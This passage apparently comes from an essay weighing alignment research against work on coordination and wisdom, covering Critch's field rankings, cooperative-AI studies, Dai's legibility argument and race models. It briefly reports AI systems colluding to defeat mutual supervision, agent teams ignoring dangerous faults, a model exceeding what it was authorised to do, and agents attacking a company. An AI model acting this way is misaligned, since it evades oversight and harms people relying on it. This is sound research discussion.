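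Dai, in *Wei Dai's Shortform*, concluded that reducing every such risk to an acceptable level probably requires a long pause in AI development, perhaps several decades. One of his examples is the welfare of AI systems, which may depend on understanding consciousness. In his comments on Carlsmith's essay, he worried that AI might overtake people in most fields while remaining bad at philosophy, and that it would then be too late to pause. He later thought of one narrow way out, in which the AI realises that it is bad at philosophy, understands how dangerous that is, and helps bring about a pause. He expected AI to lack this strategic competence by default as well, but thought developers might find this lack somewhat easier to correct than philosophical incompetence.

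## What research on coordination and wisdom consists of

A pause of the length Dai wants would help only if people used the time well. The allocation claim similarly depends on whether a researcher who left alignment for coordination or wisdom would find useful work. Research on coordination has several detailed agendas and a growing number of experiments. Research on wisdom has produced many arguments, but its experiments mostly measure how AI harms people's judgement and seldom test ways to improve it.

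### Critch's ranking of research areas

*Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety* (Critch, 2020) scores ten established fields out of 10 on three criteria, for researchers who want to prevent AI from causing human extinction or something comparably bad. Helpfulness is how far a field's results are likely to reduce that risk, given that people with other aims will use them too. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about the risk would learn from the work. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed, so a fashionable field can still be neglected. He calls the scores entirely subjective.

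| Field | What it studies | People / AI systems | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2020 | Expected neglect in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | Reliability when conditions change | None / one | 1 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Agent foundations | The theory of agents and their decisions | None / one | 3 | 8 | 8 | 7 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | Training several systems together by trial and error | None / several | 2 | 6 | 4 | 0 |
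| Preference learning | Inferring what people want | One / one | 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Side-effect minimisation | Avoiding unintended damage | One / one | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | How people and machines work together | One / one | 6 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Interpretability | Making a system's reasoning understandable | One / one | 8 | 6 | 6 | 2 |
| Fairness | Building fair treatment into algorithms | Several / one | 6 | 5 | 3 | 2 |
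| Computational social choice | Turning many people's wishes into one decision | Several / one | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Accountability | Holding people and companies responsible for what AI does | Several / several | 8 | 3 | 7 | 5 |

The three fields that involve several people average 7 for helpfulness, and the four that involve one person and one AI system average 4.75. Interpretability is the main exception, since it ties for the highest score. Critch valued it partly because companies and countries that can inspect each other's AI will find it easier to cooperate and sign treaties.

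Intent alignment is not in the table. Critch considered it a possible research direction and thought there was too little public technical work on it to judge. But he wrote that contributions to AI alignment were generally unhelpful to existential safety, partly because they speed up the release of powerful systems.

Critch ranked work on several stakeholders higher partly because companies already pay for robustness and preference learning, which they need to sell products. They have less reason to study harm that arises when two companies' systems interact, and courts are slow to give them more, because the law deals more easily with harm that has a single responsible party. He also expected companies to sell alignable AI widely rather than keep it to themselves. Society would then become too fast and complicated for people to monitor, so they would need algorithms to hold other algorithms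 to account. He thought it would be "a terrible idea" to leave the design of those algorithms to future AI, because people who had not studied the questions could not check the answers.

His other reason concerns what he calls governance demands, meaning social and political pressure for AI to have or avoid certain effects on society. A company can dismiss a demand as technically impossible if the solution is ten years of research away, but less easily if it is one year away, and less easily still if someone has published it. On this view, technical research can help create the political will to regulate.

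Daniel Filan replied that many demands for accountability are unjust or do little for safety. For example, established companies sometimes win rules that are lenient to them and strict to newcomers. Research that made such rules easier to adopt could do harm, so he hoped researchers would choose which demands to support.

In comments on Critch's post, Christiano agreed that many important problems would remain after alignment, but he questioned whether they called for this kind of research, since existing firms and governments could use aligned AI, and AI systems that represent individuals could take part in markets and democracies. He preferred to improve institutions directly and to make AI better at the tasks most useful for guiding society. He considered the latter one of the most important kinds of research apart from alignment, but he did not think computer scientists were the best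 people to do either. Both proposals are work on coordination and wisdom, so he and Critch disagreed mainly about who should do this work and how it compares with alignment.

Critch answered that giving everyone a loyal AI does not make society as a whole healthier. He wanted developers to build systems that are transparent and visibly fair from the start, because people will otherwise fight over what the systems are doing and whom they favour. Another commenter, Sammy Martin, suggested that technical research might help if experiments showed that AI systems tend to coordinate in some particular damaging way, which a new regulation might then prevent. Nobody can know in advance whether ordinary good government would be enough without such a rule.

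### Cooperative AI

A month after Critch's post, *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) proposed a field of research on how AI can help people and machines improve their joint welfare. The field would include AI agents that cooperate well, tools that help people cooperate (such as translation and group decision-making software), and theory that applies to both.

The paper organises the field around four capabilities, which it illustrates with self-driving cars. A car needs understanding to recognise that a pedestrian looking at a phone hasn't seen it. It needs communication to warn the cars behind about debris on the road. Commitment matters when one car needs to cross several lanes of traffic and another will make room only if the first promises to keep moving. Institutions, such as a well-designed congestion charge, can improve traffic for everyone.

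Alice and Bob mainly lack commitment, since both would gain from a pause if their promises were binding. But an AI that can make believable promises can also make believable threats. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that some cooperative abilities are closely related to coercive ones, and that a group can use its skill at cooperating to exclude others. Critch had a similar worry about multi-agent reinforcement learning, which helps explain that field's low score. Machines that cooperate faster and better with each other than with people might gradually displace people.

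The Cooperative AI Foundation, which supports this field, later published a much longer survey of what can go wrong. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides the failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want them to cooperate. In miscoordination, agents with the same goal fail to work together. In conflict, agents with different goals fail to cooperate even though they could all gain. In collusion, agents cooperate when people want them to compete, as when pricing systems keep prices high.

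The report identifies seven factors that can contribute to these failures: private information, network effects, selection pressures, unstable feedback between systems that adapt to each other, difficulty making commitments, weak security, and "emergent agency", where a group has goals or abilities that none of its members has. For example, several models that each pass a safety test might carry out a cyberattack together if someone gives each a harmless-looking step.

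In a section titled "Alignment is Not Enough", Hammond and colleagues argue that even capable, aligned agents with very similar objectives can produce disastrous outcomes. They therefore want more safety research on helping AI systems cooperate on behalf of their principals. They concede that such research can do less if the principals are bitterly opposed. But they expect it to be fairly rare that one side can gain only at the other's expense, and they note that well-meaning people often end up in conflicts they could have avoided.

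Their recommendations include testing models together, giving AI agents identities that others can check, making it possible to undo agents' actions, and adapting the circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too sharply. Companies will probably build some of this themselves, such as better communication protocols, which make agents more useful to customers. Tools for reporting incidents bring in little money, so governments may have to pay for them.

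Some work on coordination between machines, such as research on collusion, also serves intent alignment. Many proposals for supervising powerful AI use one system to check another, and they fail if the two collude. Hammond and colleagues found very little research on how well these proposals withstand collusion.

### Experiments with groups of AI agents

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang et al., 2026) tested which institutions get current AI models to cooperate. Six models, each told to maximise its own points, played four games in which everyone gains if all cooperate but each player is tempted not to. One was the prisoner's dilemma. In the others, players could free-ride on a shared fund, keep money entrusted to them, or undercut each other's prices. The models played against every combination of opponents and made more than 50,000 decisions.

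Left to themselves, the five newer models almost always defected, whether or not they reasoned before answering. The older GPT-4o cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers then added one of several mechanisms:

- With repetition, the same players met again and remembered the last three rounds.
- With reputation, players changed partners each round but could see what a new partner had done before. A fuller version also described how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
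- With mediation, a player could hand its decision to a neutral program whose rules everyone knew.
- With contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on what each of them did.

The prisoner's dilemma shows how a contract can encourage cooperation. Both players get 2 points if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Suppose they sign a contract under which a defector pays the other player 2 points. If the other player cooperates, defecting now brings 3 − 2 = 1 point, while cooperating brings 2. If the other player defects, cooperating brings 0 + 2 = 2 points, while defecting brings only 1 because the two payments cancel out. Each player therefore does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

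A mediator can achieve much the same by acting for players who delegate to it. It cooperates if both players delegate and defects if only one does. In the experiment, the models themselves proposed the contracts and mediators and voted on which to use.

The next table gives the average payoff on a scale where players get 0% if everyone defects and 100% if everyone cooperates. The last column comes from a simulation in which users gradually switch to the models that earn more.

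| Mechanism | Payoff with an even mix of models | Payoff after users switch |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% |
| Reputation, fuller version | 23% | Not calculated |
| Reputation, simpler version | 32% | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 59% | 99% |
| Mediation | 70% | 100% |
| Contracts | 80% | 100% |

In theory, rational players could sustain full cooperation under repetition, the fuller reputation system, mediation or contracts, so theory alone would not have predicted such large differences. The gap between the two reputation systems is small compared with the uncertainty in the figures. The last column is relevant to Critch's fear that competition eliminates the considerate. Competition eliminated the more cooperative models when there was no mechanism, but it made cooperation nearly universal under mediation, contracts or repetition.

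The researchers told the models in this experiment to be selfish, and the models served no principal with wider interests. The experiment is therefore a good test of whether an institution works when every participant is selfish, but it provides little evidence about how an aligned AI would behave if its principal also cared about other people. The researchers also enforced every contract automatically, whereas governments have no such enforcer. Tewolde and colleagues note that universal defection remains a stable outcome under all these mechanisms, so rivals may still fail to use a good one.

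Agents can fail together even when they share a goal and a principal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) asked AI to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases at an average cost of no more than $1,000 per patient. It could not do both, because catching 95% of the cases among the 100 test patients meant treating at least 27 people, which would bring the average cost to about $1,445 per patient or more.

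Either a single agent wrote the program, or a team of one manager and eight programmers did, all running on the same model. Programs written by teams of Anthropic's Mythos Preview caught a share of cases about 59 percentage points lower than programs written by a single Mythos agent. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On another task, Mythos had the smallest gap of any model, so more capable models did not always have larger gaps.

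Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed in bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program for dangerous mistakes. When they found one outside their own part of the work, they were more likely to ignore it, explain it away or treat it as someone else's job.

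Having agents review each other's code did not reliably help, nor did telling each agent that it was personally responsible for safety. The most reliable remedy combined a written safety specification with a safety lead, an agent with authority to change any part of the program. These results support Critch's claim that the safety of individual systems does not carry over to groups. They also suggest that the remedy can be simple when one principal is in charge, but rival principals would first have to agree on who appoints the safety lead.

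### Group decisions and individual reasoning

Some research on coordination also concerns wisdom, because a group that wants to act well has to work out what it wants. Hammond and colleagues suggest that governments use AI to gather citizens' views on a large scale. They also suggest that a single AI could sometimes serve several principals at once, in which case its designers would have to decide how to combine the principals' wishes.

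Developers already use a voting method to combine people's preferences, perhaps without realising it. Hammond and colleagues cite a 2024 finding that the standard way of training a model on many people's preferences amounts to a Borda count, which gives each option points according to its place in each voter's ranking. Suppose three people rank three policies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. A gets 6 points and B gets 7, so B wins although three of the five people prefer A. This may be the better outcome, since nobody ranks B last, but the choice of voting method is political, and developers should make it knowingly. Others doubt that combining preferences is the right aim, and want AI to follow principles that people could reasonably agree on.

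Most of the work on reasoning itself is at an earlier stage. In 2024 an essay competition asked for ideas on automating wisdom and philosophy. In 2025 the research organisation Forethought wrote about AI tools for "existential security", a condition in which existential risk is low and stays low. Carlsmith has also proposed how to train AI to do philosophy in a way people would endorse.

From experiments such as those on flattery and persuasion, researchers have so far learned more about how AI damages judgement than about how to protect it. The nearest thing to a tested protection is the slowed-down AI in the persuasion study. It was less persuasive, but that does not mean the people who talked to it reasoned better.

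A trial of a deliberation tool would face a similar difficulty. Researchers can easily measure whether a group reaches agreement, but a group can agree because an AI has manipulated everyone in the same direction. Researchers could randomly assign groups to an AI mediator, a human mediator or none, give them a question whose answer will become known later, and check which groups were right. For moral questions, they could show participants the best arguments the discussion had left out and ask whether they still endorsed the decision. This second test is weaker, because someone has to choose which arguments are best.

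### Whether research can solve these problems

Some people who take these problems very seriously doubt that studying them will help. Dickens (2025), in *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, lists several that would remain after alignment, including gradual disempowerment, malevolent people with powerful AI, the welfare of animals and AI systems, and moral error. (He published the essay in November 2025 with "non-alignment" in the title and changed the term the following March.)

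He argues that if AI transforms the world within ten years, researchers will not have solved these problems by then. Philosophers have made little progress on comparable problems in 300 years. Most research also addresses only one of the several problems, and getting any one wrong could be catastrophic. If there were five such problems and researchers had an independent 50% chance of solving each, the chance of solving all five would be about 3%.

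Dickens therefore wants people to work on making solutions more likely, and considers four ways to do it. They could study which approach is best, though this soon brings diminishing returns. They could pause AI development. They could build AI of about human ability, use it to work on the problems, and pause before superintelligence. Or they could try to direct superintelligence towards solving philosophy. He doubts the last because training would require experts to judge philosophy at or above the level of Kant and Hume. Experts can tell that Kant is better than an undergraduate, but may not be able to tell whether he is better than Hume. Dickens also knew of nobody working on this approach full-time.

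He prefers a pause but has doubts about that too, because most people care little about wild animals or AI welfare and might not use the time to think about either. He concedes that an aligned superintelligence might handle these questions better than people would.

One reader, calebp, replied that if people can make progress on these problems, AI of human ability should be able to as well. He was not very worried that people would align superintelligence and then find it unable to do good philosophy by human standards. But he agreed that the field has many researchers and too few people doing other things. Another reader, Tax Geek, wanted a global pause and had no idea how to help bring one about, but had some idea how to reduce the concentration of power. This is a reasonable answer to Dickens for individual careers, because the best strategy for a whole field may be one to which a particular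 person can contribute almost nothing.

Readers of *We won't solve post-alignment problems by doing research* on LessWrong disagreed with its list of problems. One thought that progress was impossible to judge only on moral error and the philosophical side of AI welfare, and that the other problems called for governance or campaigning. Another thought alignment remained the most important problem because a superintelligence with the right values would probably solve the rest. This second argument requires alignment in the wide sense, because an intent-aligned AI will solve moral problems only if its principal wants them solved.

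A reader also asked whether an AI treaty counted as one of these problems and was told that it did not, because a treaty is still a way to avoid misalignment. The objection therefore applies mainly to research on wisdom and on what happens after alignment. A pause would itself need research, for instance on how to verify an international halt.

### Missing knowledge and missing will

One way to separate these cases is to ask what would happen if someone published a complete, correct solution. People lack knowledge if they would adopt it, but if they would read it and carry on as before, they lack the will, or those who have the will lack power. Dickens gives the example of factory farming, which continues although almost all moral philosophers agree that it is wrong. The next table applies this test to the main programmes.

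| Programme | What is mainly missing | What research could add |
|---|---|---|
| Safe teams of AI agents within one company | Knowledge | Tests of which roles and procedures work |
| Agreements between different owners' AI agents | Knowledge, and someone to enforce the agreements | Contracts and mediators that AI can use reliably |
| Fair methods of group decision | Knowledge, and power to make leaders accept the result | Better voting rules and deliberation tools |
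| A verified international halt | Will | Inspection methods that rivals can trust |
| Keeping citizens' influence when AI replaces their work | Power | Early warning, and designs for laws and shared ownership |
| Protection from flattery and persuasion | Both knowledge and will | Evidence on lasting effects, and safeguards that users will accept |
| AI that is good at philosophy | Knowledge, including how to recognise success | Methods of training and checking |

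Most research on coordination addresses questions where knowledge is incomplete but researchers can tell when they are making progress. For example, they can test whether a contract raises cooperation. In AI philosophy, more effort may produce more arguments without showing which are correct, so Dickens's objection is stronger there.

Research can still help when the will to act is lacking, if Critch is right that a workable solution weakens a company's excuse for refusing to act. Better inspection methods could also make a halt more attractive to a government that would sign a treaty only if it could catch its rival cheating. But if leaders refuse because they expect to win the race, better inspection gives them no reason to change their minds, and political campaigning would probably do more.

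Institutions with the will to act could also pay for research that adds to knowledge. One of the LessWrong readers said that at least half a dozen companies and a dozen governments could each afford to hire 10,000 philosophers, social scientists and other scholars to work on these problems, and that none had. Those scholars might still disagree about metaethics, but they could certainly run the year-long trials of AI's effect on people's values that nobody has yet run.

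## Whether progress on alignment alone can do harm

If research on wisdom moves as slowly as Dickens fears, AI could become obedient long before people know what to ask of it. Some critics conclude that further alignment research could then make a good outcome less likely, even when the research succeeds. This is a stronger claim than the allocation claim, because someone can think that the next researcher would do more good working on wisdom and still welcome every advance in alignment.

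### Legible and illegible problems

Dai made this argument in November 2025, in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*. A safety problem is legible if company leaders and government policymakers can see and understand it. It is illegible if it is obscure, hard to understand or in a blind spot that many people share. Dai acknowledged that most problems fall somewhere between the two, but he treated the division as a sharp one to keep the argument simple. It has three premises:

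1. Leaders are unlikely to deploy an AI, or let others deploy it, while problems they understand appear unsolved.
2. They may well deploy it while problems they don't understand remain unsolved.
3. Solving a legible problem removes a reason to wait, so deployment comes sooner and researchers have less time for the illegible problems.

Dai concluded that work on highly legible problems has low or even negative value for preventing an existential catastrophe. He compared it to research that makes AI more capable, which also brings deployment forward. Work on illegible problems doesn't bring deployment forward. He thought making such a problem legible was almost as good as solving it, since leaders would then wait for a solution. He preferred this to working on a solution directly, because developers may never use the solution to a problem they don't recognise.

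His examples of legible problems were models that say they want to cause human extinction or that help terrorists build biological weapons. Most companies would hold back such a model. Many intent alignment problems are also legible, because an AI that ignores its users is an obviously defective product, but an AI that faithfully carries out its users' unwise requests may sell very well.

Dai had the idea while trying to work out why he felt bad about Carlsmith joining Anthropic to work on alignment, even though he had often said he wanted more philosophers in the field. He realised that he wanted philosophers to work on problems that were still illegible. One reader suggested that Carlsmith could explain those problems to Anthropic's staff, and Dai hoped he would.

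When readers asked for examples of illegible problems, Dai published *Problems I've tried to legibilize*, a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain.

| Group | Problems on Dai's list |
|---|---|
| Philosophy | The foundations of probability and decision theory; whether people could influence universes much larger than their own; how to bargain when the parties are unsure of logical or mathematical facts; metaethics; metaphilosophy |
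| Faults in particular ideas | Utilitarianism; Solomonoff induction (an idealised method of prediction that favours simple explanations); "provable" safety; having AI act on what humanity would want if it knew more and thought longer; corrigibility; Christiano's plan for using AI to help train stronger AI; two technical theories, UDASSA and UDT, about observers and decisions |
| People interacting with AI | Conflicts between people's values; moral beliefs that grow out of competition for status; desires that only some people can satisfy, such as the desire for high status; corruption by power that AI provides; deliberate and accidental manipulation by AI |
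| Strategy | The large number of separate risks, which makes short pauses much less useful than long ones; concentration of power once AI systems coordinate very well; the difficulty of winning a race while being careful; weapons that favour the attacker; people's tendency to overlook risks when they are trying to do good; AI that is bad at philosophy; the existence of illegible problems itself |

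Some of these problems have become more legible over the years, and a few, such as conflicts between people's values, hardly need explaining. Others remain obscure to nearly everyone outside Dai's circle. He felt somewhat hopeless about explaining all of them to the people who matter, though he thought future AI advisers might help if they were good enough at philosophy.

He also suggested a shortcut that came out of a discussion with a reader. Instead of explaining each problem, people could convince leaders that there are probably important problems that neither they nor their advisers can see. Leaders would then know that solving the visible problems was not enough to make deployment safe. But such a warning gives leaders no way to tell when it is safe to proceed, so it may be easier to ignore than a specific one.

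### An invented example

The following example uses invented numbers to show how successful research could reduce the chance of a good outcome. Suppose a good outcome requires both that AI is intent-aligned and that people are wise enough to use it well when developers deploy it. Suppose also that the two are independent, so the chance of a good outcome is the product of their probabilities.

| | Deployment | Chance AI is aligned | Chance people are wise enough | Chance of both |
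|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra alignment work, and unsolved problems delay deployment | Year 10 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.30 |
| Extra alignment work | Year 6 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.21 |
| No extra alignment work, but deployment comes early anyway | Year 6 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.18 |

If leaders would otherwise have waited until year 10 to deploy, the extra work lowers the chance of a good outcome from 0.30 to 0.21. It makes alignment more likely but takes away four years in which people would have become wiser. If competition would have forced deployment in year 6 anyway, the same work raises the chance from 0.18 to 0.21.

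Whether the extra work is worth doing therefore depends on how likely unsolved problems are to delay deployment. The work loses 0.09 if they would and gains 0.03 if they wouldn't, so on these numbers it does harm on average when the probability of a delay is above 25%.

The example also assumes that people use the extra years well. If their chance of being wise enough were 0.5 in both year 6 and year 10, the extra alignment work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 0.30 to 0.35. If Christiano is right that aligned AI can protect people while they reflect, they also need much less wisdom at deployment than the example assumes.

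### Whether unsolved problems delay deployment

Many of Dai's readers doubted his first premise. One of them, who called it "the halt assumption", pointed out that alignment problems were plainly unsolved and that nobody powerful was stopping. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another reader expected competition to make companies deploy a system even if someone clearly showed their leaders that it had a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe. A third thought that the right incentives can keep people from noticing problems that are easy to understand.

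One reader applied the objection to Carlsmith's work on Anthropic's model spec, a document describing how its AI should behave. The reader thought Anthropic was extremely unlikely to slow down because of a poor spec, so without Carlsmith, dangerous AI would arrive just as soon and with a worse spec.

Dai answered a similar objection by narrowing the argument. If companies release products despite known faults, he said, one can replace "legible problems" with "problems that are actually likely to hold up deployment", and the conclusion still follows. This is true, but the argument then applies only to research on those problems. It gives no reason to avoid alignment work that makes a model safer without changing when the company releases it.

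OpenAI's decision to shelve the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra is some evidence that such problems exist. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, a Reuters article from September. This looks like a failure of intent alignment that any executive can understand, and it stopped a release, as Dai's premise predicts. If researchers fix the fault, OpenAI will have one less reason to delay a release.

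But the case falls well short of the four-year delay in the example. OpenAI had an unusually strong reason to be careful, because its agents had attacked Hugging Face two months earlier. It could also keep developing AI without releasing this model to the public, and one of Dai's readers noted that a catastrophe could begin during testing or even training. Google kept releasing models that autumn. The shelving is therefore good evidence that a legible problem can delay one company's product, but weak evidence that it can delay the arrival of powerful AI.

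### Replies that accept the delay

Even if unsolved problems delay deployment, researchers may need to work on them in order to solve the obscure ones. Dai attributed a version of this reply to Christiano, in which researchers may have to align current models before they can learn to align much stronger ones, a less legible problem. Dai said he would question how much the later work depends on the earlier work, and would ask Christiano to consider whether even less legible problems might be safer and more valuable to work on.

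Another reader argued that the best time to work on a danger is often when it has become legible. Just before AI becomes dangerously capable, researchers will be able to produce a failure in the laboratory and test remedies for it. It could be a serious mistake to avoid the problem at that point because everyone understands it. Dai had compared problems that were equally easy to make progress on, but in practice a legible problem is usually easier to solve.

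Research can also delay deployment by finding new faults or showing that an accepted remedy doesn't work, which gives leaders more reasons to wait. One reader pointed out that if every defence against misuse fails when other researchers attack it, the results support more cautious policy. Dai's argument therefore applies mainly to research that removes a visible fault, or appears to.

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, worried more about side effects than about lost time. He thought people often solve legible problems in ways that make illegible ones worse. His main example was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model on people's ratings of its answers. People's preference for flattering chatbots shows how such training could make an illegible problem worse.

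Wentworth was suspicious, though, of any argument that people shouldn't do something good because others will respond badly to it. Dai replied that the same suspicion would excuse research on AI capabilities, which also does harm only if someone deploys the results before they are safe. Wentworth had already distinguished the two, because capabilities research directly builds something dangerous. The difference seems to be one of degree. Both arguments depend on predicting how others will respond, but it is easier to predict that a company will use a more capable model than that a particular safety result will lead it to release a model years earlier.

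Another reader thought that many alignment researchers already followed Dai's advice. In a 2023 talk, Buck Shlegeris said that he chose his research by imagining a company about to deploy very powerful AI and asking what he could do now to improve its alignment plan. This leads him to problems the company is not yet working on. On this reading, he and Dai disagree mainly about which problems leaders will notice by themselves. Researchers like Shlegeris may expect leaders to neglect technical faults until late, while Dai expects them to notice most of those faults but overlook philosophical problems.

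In his reply about MIRI, Dai argued that its campaign for a halt relied too heavily on the risk of misaligned AI taking over, because an alignment breakthrough would remove the public's reason to hold AI back while many other dangers remained. Campaigners who explain several dangers would be less likely to lose public support after such a breakthrough.

If Dai's argument is wrong, acting on it does harm. One reader said the argument had made them care slightly less about preventing AI from helping people build chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. If companies would release their models on the same date with or without better protection against this misuse, doing less work on protection just makes those models more dangerous.

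### Risk compensation

Alignment research could also backfire without changing when AI is deployed, if developers respond to safer technology by taking more risks with it. This is known as risk compensation. In everyday cases such as seatbelts and bicycle helmets, it usually reduces the benefit of a safety measure without eliminating it, according to Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance*.

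In the preliminary working paper *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) used a mathematical model to find when competition could reverse the benefit. Two states race to deploy a technology. In each round, a state can wait until it understands the technology better, deploy the most powerful version it can build or, if it knows enough, deploy a weaker but safer version. The powerful version improves a state's chance of winning but carries a higher risk of a disaster, which would also hurt its rival. A state that reaches the highest level of knowledge can deploy the technology without danger.

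The winner gets 0, the loser gets −*e*, and both get −1 if there is a disaster. As in Armstrong and colleagues' model, *e* stands for enmity. It is always below 1 here, so each state would rather lose than suffer a disaster.

Suppose two states are racing to build AI, and the powerful version is so dangerous that both choose the weaker one. If researchers then make the powerful version slightly safer, both states may switch to it, which would make the race as a whole more dangerous.

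The settings for one of the paper's charts can be applied to a case where the two states have equal knowledge. Enmity is 0.3. The weaker version has a 5% chance of causing a disaster and a 50% chance of failing harmlessly. The powerful version has only a 5% chance of failing harmlessly. After each round, each state has a 25% chance of reaching the highest level of knowledge.

If the powerful version has a 22% chance of causing a disaster each time a state deploys it, both states can settle on the weaker version, and the race ends in disaster about 9% of the time. If researchers reduce that risk to 19%, each state gains by switching to the powerful version while the other keeps the weaker one. Both switch, and the chance that the race ends in disaster rises to about 20%. Researchers would have to cut the powerful version's risk to about 8% to make the race as safe as it was at the start.

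Stafford and colleagues proved that this reversal occurs between equally advanced states when the weaker version is moderately effective and safe enough. When one state is ahead, they found the same pattern in numerical calculations but did not prove it. Their results describe the safest equilibrium, so states that fail to coordinate on it could face more risk.

Stafford and colleagues did not show that safety research is generally harmful. Once both states are using the powerful version, any further improvement in safety reduces the risk. Bitter rivals are more likely to be using it already, so safety research is more likely to help them than to lead them to take new risks. The researchers suggest sometimes waiting to share small improvements until they add up to a large one, or concentrating on making less powerful versions safer. They also found that reducing enmity never increased the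 risk in the safest equilibrium, which supports work on coordination but is not evidence against work on alignment.

Modeling Cooperation helped Trager build an interactive tool from a related model by the same three researchers and two colleagues. In that model, competition can cancel the whole benefit of a safety breakthrough, but the breakthrough increases risk overall only under restrictive assumptions, a case that is "highly unlikely to apply in practice". Safety improvements help most when companies care little about safety, because such companies have already pushed performance as far as is practical and can't easily trade the added safety for more performance. This result assumes that safety research doesn't make higher performance possible, which may be wrong for alignment, since a model that follows instructions better is also more useful.

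Both models concern a shared accident, and neither includes wisdom, so they give little support to Dai's worry about lost time. They do support the more general point that a safety result can affect a race differently than it would affect a single careful developer.

### When only cautious developers adopt safeguards

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p(doom)* describes another way for research to backfire. "P(doom)" is the probability that AI causes a catastrophe such as human extinction. In the paper's scenario, researchers show that AI needs more safeguards, but no government requires them. Cautious companies adopt the safeguards and slow down, while reckless companies don't, so they attract more investment and use their better models to build even better ones. Eventually the most reckless companies are in the lead.

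The essay recommends spending more on policy, ideally without cutting research, so that governments can impose the same safeguards on everyone. It says its weakest premise may be that caution slows a company down. The argument also applies only to research that adds to the alignment tax. If researchers find a way to achieve the same safety with a lower tax, cautious companies lose less by adopting it and reckless ones have less reason to refuse.

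Companies that fall behind may also become less cautious. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people played a simplified race and could try to go faster by choosing unsafe development. Players who were behind tended to choose it more, and players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices. Stafford and colleagues found a similar effect in their model of hostile rivals, provided that the one behind still has a reasonable chance of winning. If it is too far behind, it gives up and the race becomes safer. Players in a game have much less to lose than a company or a state does, so the experiment is better evidence of the effect's direction than of its size.

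### The order in which people solve the problems

The critics' case does not have to depend on deployment dates or on careless developers. In 2022, *Intent alignment should not be the goal for AGI x-risk reduction* argued that solving intent alignment first could make the remaining problems harder to solve. ("AGI" means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, and "x-risk" means existential risk.)

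The essay's preferred goal was "societal alignment", in which AI learns and follows shared values that people choose democratically and update regularly. Human institutions, rather than AI, would settle conflicts between those values. If intent alignment came first, the people with obedient AI would suddenly have much more power than everyone else, and their advantages would probably grow. They would have a reason to obstruct societal alignment, since it would require them to give up some of that power. If societal alignment came first, AI that followed shared values could help prevent people from building or misusing AI that obeyed only its owner.

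In the discussion that followed, the essay's author concluded that research is a net negative if it both advances AI capabilities and brings intent-aligned AI closer, and thought most technical alignment research at the time did both. Intent alignment would later help with societal alignment only if everyone with access to obedient AI wanted much the same things, though researchers might assume that it will help.

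One commenter agreed that intent alignment was not enough but defended the attention it received. Some researchers doubt that anyone can yet get a powerful AI to pursue any goal without also seeking power or cheating. Yudkowsky's example is asking an AI to make two strawberries that are identical down to their cells without causing anything strange or disruptive. The author replied, correctly, that this difficulty affects societal alignment just as much, but that supports the commenter's case. If developers can't get an AI to copy a strawberry safely, they can't get it to follow democratic values either, so both goals depend on much of the same technical work.

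Another commenter claimed that strong enough intent alignment would include societal alignment, because people's requests carry an unspoken condition that the AI should not disrupt society. The author answered that many people do want to disrupt society or harm others. The unspoken condition protects the public from accidents caused by well-meaning principals, but not from Herd's attacker.

Others disagreed about who should have access to intent-aligned AI. One thought distributing AI widely would prevent a few people from gaining too much power. Another hoped that a thoughtful, altruistic team would use the first intent-aligned AI to extend its own philosophical thinking, and then act on the conclusions. The second commenter thought the greatest danger was that a complete solution to intent alignment would spread to companies and malicious people while they still had time to build powerful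 AI of their own, and that this might be a reason to keep the solution secret. The author expected an outcome somewhere between wide access and control by conscientious philosophers.

Keeping a solution secret would prevent some misuse, but it would leave other developers building powerful AI without knowing how to align it. It would also concentrate power in whoever had the secret, the result the essay argued against. A commenter who works on AI for society as a whole thought that work was neglected for the more ordinary reason that many technical researchers find it less interesting and would rather not deal with competing groups who might become angry with them. The commenter expected the work to grow mainly when laws and regulators banned some uses of unaligned AI, which would create demand for it without anyone having to hold back research on intent alignment.

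## How research effort should be divided

Most people in this debate think another alignment researcher would do some good, but they disagree about whether that person would do more good working on coordination or wisdom. In 2018, Christiano and Dai compared numbers on one part of this question, which was how many people should work on alignment and how many on preventing value corruption.

### The estimates of 2018

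Christiano thought there was more than a one-in-three chance that AI would be "solidly superhuman" within 20 subjective years, meaning years measured by how much thinking people and machines do. If that happened, he expected misalignment to destroy about 20% of the value of the future. Together these estimates give an expected loss of about 7%, or roughly 0.3% per subjective year. He said he put alignment first only because of numbers like these, and that different evidence could change his mind. He guessed work on how society's values change was perhaps 10 times less cost-effective than alignment work, though he thought someone should do a proper calculation.

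Dai considered value corruption about as dangerous as badly motivated AI and put both risks above 20% if superhuman AI arrived in the same period. He and Christiano therefore roughly agreed about the danger of misalignment but differed greatly on value corruption, and Dai wasn't sure how to argue the point.

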